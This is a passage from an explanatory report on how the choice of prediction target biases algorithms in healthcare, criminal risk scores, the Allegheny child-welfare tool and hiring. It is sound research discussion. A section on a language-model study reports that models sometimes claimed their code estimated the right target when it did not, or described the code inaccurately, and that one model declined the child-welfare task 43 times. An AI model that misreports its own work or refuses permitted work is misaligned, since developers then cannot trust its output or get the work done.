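Developers who have several plausible labels can compare them before building a full system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes AEquity, a method for doing this with little data. The researchers labeled 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, by total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. They report that this sample, which had equal numbers of Black and white patients, was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. Such a comparison is useful when one label is clearly better, but it can't reveal a flaw that all the labels share.

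Developers can also combine labels, as the manufacturer did. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways. An index model predicts each outcome separately, puts the predictions on a common scale and adds them up with chosen weights. An index variable combines the recorded outcomes first, and developers then train one model to predict the total. With ordinary linear regression, the two methods give the same scores if they use the same scaling, because each prediction is a weighted sum of recorded outcomes and the order of adding makes no difference.

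The weights can decide who gets help. In this made-up example, three patients compete for two places, and higher scores come first.

| Patient | Cost only | Equal weights | 5% cost, 95% chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: high predicted cost, few predicted conditions | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.58 |
| B: lower predicted cost, more predicted conditions | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| C: high on both | 2.10 | 1.80 | 1.53 |

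C gets a place whatever the weights are. The other place goes to A until the weight on chronic conditions passes about 53%, and then to B. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call patients like C stable points and patients like A and B flippable.

They applied the idea to a partly synthetic copy of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Changing the weights on total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions could change the decision for nearly 5% of patients. When they kept a single target and allowed slightly less accurate models, the decision could change for about 1% of patients if the target was chronic conditions and just over 2% if it was total cost. The choice of target therefore affected more people than the choice among good models of one target. When the program had room for 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were the same under every set of weights,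 so the hospital can defend those decisions without defending its weights.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also searched for the weights that would put the most Black patients in the top 3%, and found 5% on total cost, 0% on avoidable cost and 95% on chronic conditions. The resulting index still captured a reasonable share of all three outcomes. But with weights this lopsided, it probably ranked patients much as the chronic-conditions model alone would, so most of the benefit seems to come from including a better label.

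The search maximized one group's share of places, which is a different aim from finding the sickest patients. The two aims agreed in this data because Black patients were underserved relative to their health. In other data, the same search could produce weights that select healthier members of a group. A hospital therefore still has to measure health need separately to judge the result.

Some agencies already use indexes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool for prioritizing homeless people for housing adds up the predicted chances of three events within a year: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits. Simply adding the predictions is also a choice of weights, because it treats a ten-point rise in the chance of a jail booking as equal to the same rise in the chance of a mental health admission.

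### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

A developer may not know what the right target is but still know what a model should not be predicting. For instance, an admissions model should predict success at law school and should not simply identify applicants' race. This is a question of discriminant validity. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns it into a statistical test:

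1. The developer lists one or more acceptable outcomes, such as grades, and one unacceptable outcome, such as race.
2. Using data kept out of training, the developer converts the model's score into a calibrated probability for each outcome. This shows how much the score reveals about race, even if nobody designed it as an estimate of race.
3. For each person, the developer calculates the prediction error for every outcome and ranks the outcomes from best to worst predicted.
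4. The developer checks whether the unacceptable outcome's average rank is worse than chance would produce, by shuffling each person's errors among the outcomes many times.

A model passes if it predicts the unacceptable outcome clearly worse than the acceptable ones. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the model may have a real problem or the sample may be too small. The test allows some correlation with race, since unequal schooling can make race correlate with grades too.

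Coston applied this test to a model that used law school applicants' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%, but failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students.

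The 91% figure sounds worse than it is, because 93% of the students were white. A score with no information would translate into a 93% chance of being white for every student. For a white student, the usual logarithmic error would be −ln 0.93, or about 0.07. For first-year grades, where about half the students are above the median, it would be −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A useless score would therefore appear to predict race better than grades for nearly every white student.

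Coston's other figures still support concern about this model. Its AU-ROC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race, 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.76 for the bar exam. Coston also tested a model trained to hide race, which did not pass either. That result is harder to interpret because that model's scores correlated at only 0.10 with race and at 0.14 to 0.21 with the three measures of success.

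A health system could avoid the problem by comparing equally common outcomes. It could check whether its score identifies the tenth of patients with the highest spending better than the tenth with the most uncontrolled illness. If it does, the score is closer to a measure of spending than of need. Coston recommends that developers reconsider the target if the model keeps failing, and warns against adjusting the model until it passes.

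Passing the test doesn't show that an acceptable outcome is a good one to predict. When Coston tested COMPAS, a risk score used in criminal courts, the results did not establish that it predicts rearrest better than it identifies people under 25. Even if they had, rearrest could still be a poor measure of crime.

### Diagnoses also depend on access to care

The number of chronic conditions seems closer to need than cost does, but a condition usually enters the records only after a patient sees a doctor who recognizes it. Suppose patients in two groups have five conditions each, and doctors diagnose 90% of them in one group and 80% in the other. The records show an average of 4.5 conditions in the first group and 4.0 in the second. A model trained on those records would rank the second group lower, although both groups are equally sick.

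This objection doesn't justify using cost as a target. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the real difference in health at the same score was larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured. But a model trained on diagnoses can then keep part of the bias. Test results help because they can reveal undiagnosed high blood pressure or diabetes, but only in patients who were tested.

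*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before hospitals use it, sets three conditions for a measure of need. The measure must not be calculated from the training label or from the features behind that label. A clinician must be able to defend it as tracking need rather than use of care. It must come from outside the data that feeds the model. The framework then tests for a rank correlation of at least 0.70 between this measure and the model's scores. If no available measure meets the conditions, the model neither passes nor fails, and the result is only a reason to find a better measure.

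The count of chronic conditions can't meet the first requirement for a model that was trained on it. The same concern applies to the manufacturer's 84% reduction in bias if the health part of its index used the same count that measured the bias, because some improvement would then be expected automatically. A more convincing check would compare the new scores with a separate measure, such as blood pressure readings from a random sample of patients.

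Uneven records also affect features. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) examines family medical history, which was underreported to different degrees for Black and white participants. A model that ignored race underestimated Black participants' risk. When the researchers added race, Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Earlier work had warned that such adjustments could reduce Black patients' access to screening, but here the effect was the opposite. Whether adding race helps therefore depends on which part of the data is wrong.

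### Training on patients' pain

Developers can sometimes avoid the choice between flawed records by collecting a new label. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) cites a study of knee pain as an example of machine learning intended to remedy a disparity. Emma Pierson, Obermeyer and colleagues published the study in *Nature Medicine* in 2021.

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 using X-rays. The grading system is decades old and came from studies of white British people. Black patients tend to report more pain than other patients with the same grade, which had led researchers to suspect causes outside the knee, such as stress. But the grades could also have been missing something inside the knee.

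A model trained to predict radiologists' grades would have learned to miss what the radiologists missed. Pierson and colleagues instead trained a neural network, using only X-rays as input, mainly to predict the pain patients reported on a questionnaire. They used data from 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, and tested the model on patients whose data had not been used in training.

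They then measured how much of the difference in pain between groups remained among people whose X-rays the radiologist or the model rated equally severe. The pain scale has 100 points.

| Groups compared | Difference in pain | After adjusting for the radiologist's grade | After adjusting for the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
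| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologist's grade accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, and the model's prediction for 43%. Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to have a physical cause that shows up on an X-ray. The model probably didn't achieve this by detecting patients' race from the images, because it also predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group.

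The makeup of the training data mattered as well as the label. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the model explained 2.3 times as much of the racial difference as the radiologist's grade did. Models trained on diverse samples of the same size explained 4.9 times as much on average. A team can therefore lose much of the benefit of a better label by collecting it from too narrow a group.

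The new measure could affect who gets a knee replacement, since doctors are more likely to offer surgery to patients whose X-rays show severe damage. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that required both severe pain and severe damage on the X-ray. Using the model's prediction instead of the radiologist's grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. An X-ray can contain signs of pain without showing that surgery would relieve it, and nobody has shown that the additional patients would benefit.

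Reported pain is an imperfect label too, because people with the same damage may describe their pain differently. The model explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologist's grade. The researchers also couldn't tell which features of the knee the model was using, so a surgeon who saw a high score would not know what to repair.

The main practical obstacle is that few hospitals have the data. According to presentation slides published by the National Academies, every hospital's image archive holds X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays paired with patients' accounts of their pain are much harder to find. Hospitals could start collecting these accounts by adding a short questionnaire to each knee X-ray appointment.

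## Risk of crime and of child abuse: predicting what agencies record

Courts and child protection agencies rarely have anything like a blood test, which can reveal an illness that no doctor has diagnosed. Their databases record whom the police arrested and which children a judge removed from home, but not every crime or every child who came to harm. Developers of risk scores in both fields therefore train their models on officials' actions, and officials use the scores to decide what to do next.

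### Offense, arrest, charge and conviction

Judges use risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Liu and colleagues report that over 60% of Americans live in places that use these scores. Most scores estimate the chance of a new arrest within a set period, but a judge wants to know whether the person will commit a crime.

Several people have to act before a crime enters the records. A victim or witness reports it, or an officer sees it. The police identify a suspect and decide to make an arrest. A prosecutor decides whether to bring a charge, and a court convicts or acquits. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which victims had reported about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. In the 16 states the paper studied, police made an arrest in about half of the simple assaults they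 knew about. If victims report simple assaults as often as other violent crimes, about 20% of simple assaults lead to an arrest. If prosecutors then charged 80% of the people arrested and courts convicted three-quarters of those charged, about 12% of simple assaults would lead to a conviction.

Using convictions rather than arrests as the label excludes some wrongful arrests but misses more crimes. The label then depends on the choices of prosecutors and courts as well as those of the police.

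### Same behavior, different scores

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 200 who will commit a crime in the next two years. The police will arrest half of these offenders in group A and a quarter of them in group B, and will arrest nobody by mistake. The label is therefore 1 for 100 people in group A and 50 in group B.

A model trained on these labels, with features such as neighborhood that tell the groups apart, gives an average risk score of 10% in group A and 5% in group B. The developers check calibration by comparing scores with labels, and the model passes in both groups because police arrested 10% of group A and 5% of group B. But 20% of each group committed a crime, so the average score is half the true rate in group A and a quarter of it in group B.

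This can decide who goes to jail. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, half with a 32% chance of offending and half with an 8% chance. The scores are then 16% and 4% in group A, and 8% and 2% in group B. A court that detains everyone who scores above 10% would detain 500 people from group A, 340 of whom would not have committed a crime. It would detain nobody from group B, although 500 people there are just as likely to offend.

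Fairness tests have the same weakness if they treat arrests as the truth. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Critics replied that its scores were calibrated and that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Fogliato and colleagues point out that much of the later research treated rearrest as the truth. The table illustrates the problem with two imaginary tools and the groups above. Each cell gives the figure for group A, then group B.

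| Measure | Tool that flags everyone the police will arrest | Tool that flags everyone who will offend |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged people whom the police arrest | 100%, 100% | 50%, 25% |
| Share of people without an arrest whom the tool flags | 0%, 0% | 11%, 16% |
| Share of offenders whom the tool flags | 50%, 25% | 100%, 100% |

By both measures that use arrests, the tool that finds every offender looks biased against group B. The tool that predicts arrests looks perfect, though it misses half of the offenders in group A and three-quarters of those in group B. Developers can't calculate the share of offenders that a tool flags, because they don't know who committed crimes. If they adjust a score until it passes tests based on arrests, they may make it less fair to people who behave alike.

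Researchers have also proved that when groups have different rearrest rates, a score generally cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags across those groups. In this example, both groups offend at the same rate, so the conflict would come entirely from policing.

### Arrests as a measure of violent crime

Police can largely choose where to look for crimes such as drug dealing and speeding. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites two studies that measured such offenses independently of police records. In Seattle, researchers used surveys and fieldwork to estimate who was delivering drugs. They found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Other researchers measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that ticketing varied between neighborhoods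 even after accounting for how much people sped.

Several criminologists think arrests for violent crimes are a better proxy for offending. Police have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a serious assault than for drug possession. The racial makeup of the people they arrest for violence roughly matches victims' survey descriptions of their attackers. Earlier studies of violent crimes known to the police found that Black offenders were, if anything, less likely to be arrested than white offenders. Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein concluded that violent arrests could be an almost unbiased measure of how much each racial group takes part in violent crime.

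Fogliato and colleagues tested this on about 3.5 million violent crimes that police in 16 states reported to the FBI from 2007 to 2016. Each crime had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white.

| Crime | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
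| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Much of the racial gap came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, and 26% of these assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57% of the offenders were Black, and 54% of the assaults led to an arrest. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, and that people who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Departments may also record crimes differently, and the data don't show how much each explanation contributes.

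A score trained on arrests from both cities would tend to underestimate how likely people in Memphis are to commit another assault. That helps defendants there but leaves their possible victims less protected. For drug offenses, the score probably overestimates the risk for members of racial minorities, since there is ample evidence that police arrest them more readily for such offenses. A score that predicts any new arrest combines both errors.

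Arrest rates also differ by type of crime. Across all the incidents in the 16 states, 24% of rapes and 50% of aggravated assaults led to an arrest. Suppose two people each have a 20% chance of committing another crime, which would be a rape for one and an aggravated assault for the other. At those rates, a model that predicts arrests would give the first a risk of about 5% and the second a risk of 10%, and a judge might treat the more dangerous person more leniently.

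The case for using violent arrests as a proxy is stronger when comparing racial groups as a whole than when comparing defendants from different cities or with different kinds of past crimes. Murder arrests are the best proxy in the table, with a high arrest rate and a fairly small racial gap. But murders were only about 0.3% of the crimes in the data, so a model would have very few examples to learn from. The study also covers only crimes that police knew about, and some departments may have left out crimes that didn't lead to an arrest.

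### Why an extra feature can make a score worse

If policing differs so much between places, it seems sensible to tell the model where each person lives. This can backfire. Suppose that in each of two neighborhoods, half of the residents have an 80% chance of committing an offense in any year and the other half have a 20% chance. Police catch half of the offenders in the heavily policed neighborhood and a quarter of them in the other. Among people with no arrest last year, these are the chances for this year:

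| | Heavily policed neighborhood | Lightly policed neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| Commits an offense | 44% | 47% |
| Gets arrested | 22% | 12% |

A clean record is better evidence of good behavior where the police catch more offenders, so people with clean records in the heavily policed neighborhood are slightly less likely to offend than people with clean records in the other neighborhood. But a model trained on arrests gives them nearly twice the score. If the developers leave neighborhood out of the model's inputs, it gives everyone with a clean record the same score, which is a smaller mistake.

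*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* proves a general version of this. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the features already in the model and Z a possible extra feature. Suppose that, among people with the same X, Z correlates positively with Y′ and negatively with Y, or the reverse. If the model's predictions change linearly with Z, leaving Z out reduces the average squared error in predicting Y. The usual advice to include every available feature is right if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features.

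The researchers then used 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. One model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests, and another also knew whether the arrest had taken place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knew who had really committed new crimes, so the researchers simulated this with a formula:

P(new offense) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ

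Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 for any other, and ρ sets how the district relates to crime. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests in a heavily policed district, the chance of a new offense is 43% if ρ is 0, 31% if it is −0.5 and 55% if it is 0.5. The simpler model identified future offenders better when ρ was negative, and the fuller model did better when ρ was sufficiently positive.

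Developers can calculate how a feature relates to arrests, but they have to assume how it relates to crime. They can at least test a range of assumptions, as the researchers did, to see whether the choice of features depends on them.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score since August 2016 to help staff respond to calls about children. Staff must investigate reports of abuse, but they can choose to close other reports without an investigation, including reports that a child is at risk of harm (Allegheny County Department of Human Services [DHS], 2024). This is called screening out. Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) lists 15,768 reports in 2017, of which 11,751 were not subject to mandatory investigation.

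The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20, and each score covers 5% of the cases used to develop the tool. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes how the developers chose the tool's targets. The first version combined two models.

| | Removal model | Re-referral model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A court orders the child's removal from home within two years | Somebody reports the child again within two years |
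| Cases it applies to | Families that staff investigate | Families that staff screen out |
| Whose actions produce the label | Caseworkers, lawyers and judges | Members of the public, teachers and others who call |
| In use | Since 2016 | 2016 to 2018 |

Staff saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. If one child scored 12 and 15 on the two models and another scored 7 and 11, staff saw 15.

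The county dropped the re-referral model in November 2018. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, so a high score did not always mean that a child was in danger. Racial disproportion was also largest at the reporting stage, and the model tended to overrepresent Black children. Staff found its high scores less convincing, and once the removal model was available, the re-referral model did not help to identify children who later went to the hospital with injuries.

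Dropping it made the removal score more important. If any child in the family scores above 17 and a child aged 16 or under is involved, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor who disagrees must explain why in writing. The developers expected this default to apply to 24% of reports. The effect is roughly that families are investigated by default if they resemble those whose children the courts removed after past investigations.

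### Whether removal tracks harm

Allegheny County DHS's public description, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the score as "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts removal from home. Harm and removal differ because a child can suffer abuse that nobody discovers, and a judge may remove a child who would have been safe at home if the family had received help. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that they had to predict "measures of child maltreatment defined by the child protection system".

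They therefore compared the scores with the records of the hospital that treats most of the county's children. The table gives odds ratios for hospital visits after a report, comparing families under the high-risk rule with all others. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Reason for the visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
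| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The hospital's records do not depend on the county's decision to remove a child, so they are useful as some evidence that the score has some connection with real harm. But the link was weaker for Black children, so a high score is weaker evidence of danger for them.

The developers included cancer as a check, since abuse doesn't cause it, and saw no strong correlation. That is a fair summary for all children together, but among children who were not Black, the ratio for cancer (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43) was slightly higher than the ratio for injuries from abuse. Some of the link between scores and hospital visits may come from something other than abuse, such as differences in general health or in how families use the hospital.

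### The ACLU's critique and the county's reply

In 2023, Marissa Gerchick and colleagues published an audit based on data and model weights that the county had given them. Their summary, the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, argues that the tool's technical choices are really policy decisions. (The ACLU is a US civil liberties organization.)

One such choice is to show staff a single result for the whole family. In the audit's example, three children score 5, 10 and 18, and the family falls under the high-risk rule because of the 18, even though the report is about the child who scored 5. When the researchers applied this rule to the development data, it labeled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high risk. Scores for individual children differed much less between the two groups, and differences in the number of children did not explain the gap. The developers had mostly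 reported accuracy for individual children, although staff act on the result for the household.

The researchers also questioned the choice of features. Someone had a juvenile probation record in 27% of Black households and 9% of others. Such a record can raise a family's score however old it is. When the researchers removed all juvenile probation data and retrained the model, its AU-ROC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing mental health and addiction records also made little difference. Yet among otherwise identical cases, the score was up to three points higher if the person accused of mistreating the child had a record of mental health or addiction treatment. Treatment that families pay for privately is usually missing from the county's data.

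These comparisons are good evidence that the county could have left out some contested features with little loss of accuracy in predicting removals. But if probation records make a judge more likely to remove a child without making harm more likely, the small amount they add to AU-ROC is a flaw. The audit could not test this because it had no direct measure of harm.

Its most basic objection is that the tool influences the same agency actions it predicts. A high score leads to an investigation, which can lead to a removal, and the removal makes the prediction count as correct. This loop could not have affected the labels described in the 2019 report, which ended in July 2016, a month before the county started using the tool. It could affect later versions trained on newer cases, and any attempt to judge the tool by the removals that follow its scores.

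Ho and Burke (2023) reported in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination* that the US Justice Department had been examining the tool over concerns about families with disabilities.

The county had not commented on the audit when the researchers published it, despite two requests. But its list of frequently asked questions already covered whether the tool "just" predicts the child welfare system's decisions. The county answered that a judge decides on removal, with lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, so the outcome is "reasonably independent" of the agency. It added that outcomes entirely outside the system are often too rare to predict.

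A judge's review makes removal a better label than a caseworker's opinion. But judges mostly see families that the agency has investigated and brought to court. If caseworkers investigate one neighborhood more thoroughly than another, they will bring more cases from it, even if every judge is impartial.

### The risk if nobody acts

Hotline staff need to know what will happen to a child if they do not investigate. Even a perfect record of harm would show only what happened after staff had made their decisions, and many of the families in the records received an investigation and help.

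Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this kind of mismatch target specification bias. It arises when the recorded outcome differs from the target as decision-makers define it, often because they want to know what would happen under a different decision. Tal's example is a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One program learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Doctors knew asthma was dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. The records of deaths were correct, but a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit could have sent asthma patients home.

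Staff need to know the average outcome among children with given features if staff screened all of them out. This is usually written E[Y(0) | X], where E is the average, Y(0) is the outcome a child would have if staff did nothing, and X is what staff know about the case. An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under whatever decisions staff made in the past.

Suppose staff receive 1,000 reports with the same features. They investigate 800 of the families and help them, and 10% of those children later come to harm. They screen out the other 200, and 40% of those children come to harm. The recorded rate is (80 + 80) / 1,000, or 16%. If the two sets of families were alike to begin with, the risk without an investigation is 40% for the whole group. In a second group of 1,000 reports, with different features, 20% of the children come to harm whether or not staff investigate.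 A model that predicts the recorded rate ranks the second group above the first, because 20% is higher than 16%, and so directs staff away from the families they could help most.

As with the job-training records, a developer can estimate E[Y(0) | X] by fitting the model only to the untreated cases, which here are those that staff screened out. The developer can also give those cases more weight. Staff here screened out one case in five, so each screened-out case would count five times. Both methods can go wrong if staff investigate when a caller sounds frightened and the database does not record the caller's tone. Both also need screened-out cases with every combination of features, and Allegheny's high-risk rule makes such cases scarcer by making investigation the default for the highest scores.

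By this standard, the county kept the less suitable model, because the removal model estimates what happens if staff investigate. The re-referral model estimated what happens if they don't. The county had good reasons to distrust re-referral as a measure of harm, but it can't simply use removal instead in a model of screened-out cases, since a court is unlikely to remove a child whose family nobody investigates. To estimate the risk of not investigating, the county needs an outcome that can be recorded without the agency's involvement, such as a hospital visit.

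Similarly, a judge needs to know what a defendant would do if released, but the records contain that outcome only for defendants whom earlier judges released.

### Whether language models choose this target

Zhang and Coston built one of their tests around this hotline decision. They created artificial records that resembled Allegheny's, with a column for whether somebody reported the child again within six months. The correct target was the risk of a new report if staff screened the case out. They gave the 11 language models seven prompts with different amounts of guidance, and asked for 30 answers to each prompt for each data set. This produced 9,240 answers across child welfare, healthcare and employment.

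The newer models gave 34 correct child-welfare answers without guidance. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 24 of these and Claude Fable 5.1 gave seven, while the other three new models together gave three correct answers out of 90. A developer who sends the same request to a different model could therefore get a different target.

A plain description of how investigations affect outcomes was enough for the newer models to choose the right target in the child-welfare task, but the older models did so in only 51% of their answers. When told to train only on screened-out cases, the older models did so in 99% of their answers. However, correct code rarely came with the assumptions under which the method works. With that same prompt, only 2% of the older models' correct answers and 21% of the newer models' named any of them.

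When older models were given a plain description of the setting, 8% of their answers either claimed to estimate the right target when the code did not, or described the code inaccurately. The rate for newer models was 0.15%. One older model, GPT-5 Sol, declined to build the child-welfare model 43 times.

Another language model graded the answers, and nobody ran the code. The grading seems reliable for the main result, since a researcher who checked 105 of the newer models' answers agreed with 104 of the grades. But even a correct answer in this test predicts new reports, which Allegheny stopped predicting because they were a poor measure of harm.

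### Whether agencies should make these predictions

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2022), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan question whether organizations should use systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future. According to Zhang and Coston, the paper argues that these systems share recurring harms and limitations, so developers should have to justify using them.

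For the Allegheny tool, this would mean showing that removal corresponds to harm closely enough in every group, and that children do better when staff see the score. High accuracy in predicting removal would not establish either. If the county couldn't show both, it would have to stop using the score, even if nobody had a better one.

The main reply is that people already make these decisions using the same flawed records. Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, it required hotline staff to look up a family's history, including records from jails and mental health services, but staff had trouble making sense of them in the time available. They screened out one in four of the children whom the model would have marked for investigation. They also investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases, of which 1% led to a placement in foster care within two years. Two ethicists who reviewed the plan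 saw "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure", and Allegheny County DHS (2019) endorsed their judgment.

Staff seem to have been inconsistent, but the evidence that they chose the wrong cases relies on later reports and removals, the same labels that critics dispute. The ethicists' argument has a similar weakness, because the most accurate predictor of removal may not be the best predictor of harm.

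Evidence about the tool's effect on decisions is more helpful. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, and found that it reduced the gap between Black and white children in how often staff investigated and how often investigations ended in removal. Two of the three researchers had helped to build the tool, so an independent replication would be valuable. Another study, which the ACLU cites, found that staff who sometimes overruled the tool produced smaller racial gaps in investigations than if they had followed it strictly. The two findings are compatible, since staff with the score may treat families more equally than either staff or the score would alone, though smaller gaps do not prove that children are safer.

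In 2017, New Jersey largely replaced cash bail with a system in which judges consult a risk score. Liu and colleagues report a large fall in pretrial detention since then, but warn that the effects of such scores are difficult to separate from those of wider reforms. California's voters rejected a similar plan after advocacy groups objected that such scores were inaccurate and biased.

The reply about human judgment also leaves out a difference in scale. A caseworker who gives too much weight to an old jail record affects only the families they handle, and a colleague may weigh the record differently. A model applies the same weight to every family in the county. This consistency makes the mistake easier to find and correct if outsiders can examine the model, as the ACLU's researchers could, but until someone corrects it, a family can't hope for a different answer from another caseworker.

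## Good employees: choosing a hiring target, and what the law requires

Employers can record far more of what they care about than a court or a child abuse hotline can. They see their staff every day and keep figures on sales, attendance and how long people stay. They still have to decide which of these measures define a good employee, and a hiring model is then used to find applicants who fit that definition. Discrimination law limits this choice, mainly when a target excludes one group more than another.

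### Sales, tenure, punctuality or a rating

Barocas and Selbst list higher sales, shorter production times and longer tenure as measurable definitions of a "good" employee. An employer can set a threshold, such as staying for more than a certain number of months, or have the model predict the actual figure, such as how many months each applicant will stay, and rank applicants by it. This made-up table shows how four applicants for one sales job would do if hired.

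| Applicant | Sales per month | Months in the job | Days late per year | Manager's rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | 14 | 12 | 3.8 |
| B | $30,000 | 60 | 20 | 3.5 |
| C | $28,000 | 30 | 1 | 3.9 |
| D | $35,000 | 36 | 6 | 4.6 |

A model that predicted these outcomes perfectly would pick A for monthly sales, B for tenure, C for punctuality and D for the manager's rating. If the employer chose total sales (monthly sales multiplied by tenure), B would come first with $1.8 million, compared with $700,000 for A. But B comes last on punctuality and the manager's rating.

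Choosing tenure as the target can lead a model to use where people live, even though tenure seems neutral. Evolv, a company that predicted staff turnover, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. According to Barocas and Selbst, it left distance out because many neighborhoods are racially segregated. Kenexa, an assessment company that IBM bought in 2012, scored applicants for call-center and fast-food jobs lower if they had longer commutes, according to notes on an online excerpt of Barocas and Selbst's essay. Tenure also depends on the employer. Better training or more family-friendly hours might persuade people to stay, but a model trained on past departures treats turnover as a property of the applicants.

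A manager's rating covers more of the job than sales or attendance do, but managers may apply different standards. If they have rated disabled employees lower for equally good work, the model learns to predict lower ratings for similar applicants. Even accurate sales figures can reflect prejudice, because a hostile workplace can make people sell less.

Some employers use their own past choices as the target. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using earlier admission decisions as examples. The program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, as the staff who made those decisions apparently had. Its target was whether the school's staff would have admitted an applicant, not whether the applicant would become a good doctor.

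### FairTargetSim

*FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents a free online simulator that lets people define a good employee in two ways and compare which applicants each definition selects. The simulator imitates a common type of hiring software, in which an employer names some current employees it considers good, those employees play games that test their memory and other mental abilities, and a model looks for applicants with similar results.

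The simulator uses real results from an online test battery that Jaffe and colleagues published in 2022. Gala and colleagues grouped its eleven tests into five traits: memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and behavioral restraint. The simulator then works as follows:

1. The user moves sliders to set how much each trait matters, once for model A and once for model B.
2. For each definition, the program calculates everyone's weighted average score.
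3. It draws 100 people at random from the top 15% and labels them 1, for "good". Everyone else gets a 0, including the rest of the top 15%.
4. It gives the 100 good examples different weights in training, from 0.99 for the highest scorer down to 0.01 for the lowest.
5. It trains a model on each set of labels and shows whom the two models select, by gender, age, education and nationality.

Suppose someone scores 0.9 for memory, 0.4 for reasoning and 0.5 for each of the other traits. If memory gets 60% of the weight and the others get 10% each, their score is 0.73. If reasoning gets the 60% instead, their score is 0.48. The same person may be in the top 15% under the first definition but probably not under the second.

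In one comparison that Gala and colleagues report, the median score of American candidates was about 0.57 under the first definition and 0.63 under the second. Because the labels depend on rank, this increase doesn't necessarily favor Americans. If everyone else's scores rose by 0.10, a typical American would be further from the top 15% despite having a higher score. To see who gains, a user has to look at the charts of selected applicants.

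Gala and colleagues call the differences between definitions "stark" and say that they often change the makeup of the selected group considerably. They illustrate this with example charts but do not measure the size of the differences across many definitions. Some of the difference between two models may also come from the random draw. If 1,000 people are in the top 15% and the program draws 100 of them at random each time, two draws under the same definition will have only about ten people in common. Users can check for this by setting the sliders identically for both models.

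The data cannot show which definition is better, because they contain test results but no record of how anyone did at work. They also lack information about race. The simulator was built to show that a definition can affect who gets hired, and it does that well. Its creators suggest that real employers combine several managers' judgments, or several measures such as sales and time to promotion, into an index, as hospitals can do for health need.

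### When a choice of target breaks the law

In the United States, the main law on job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Other federal laws cover age and disability. Lawyers distinguish between disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group without good enough reason.

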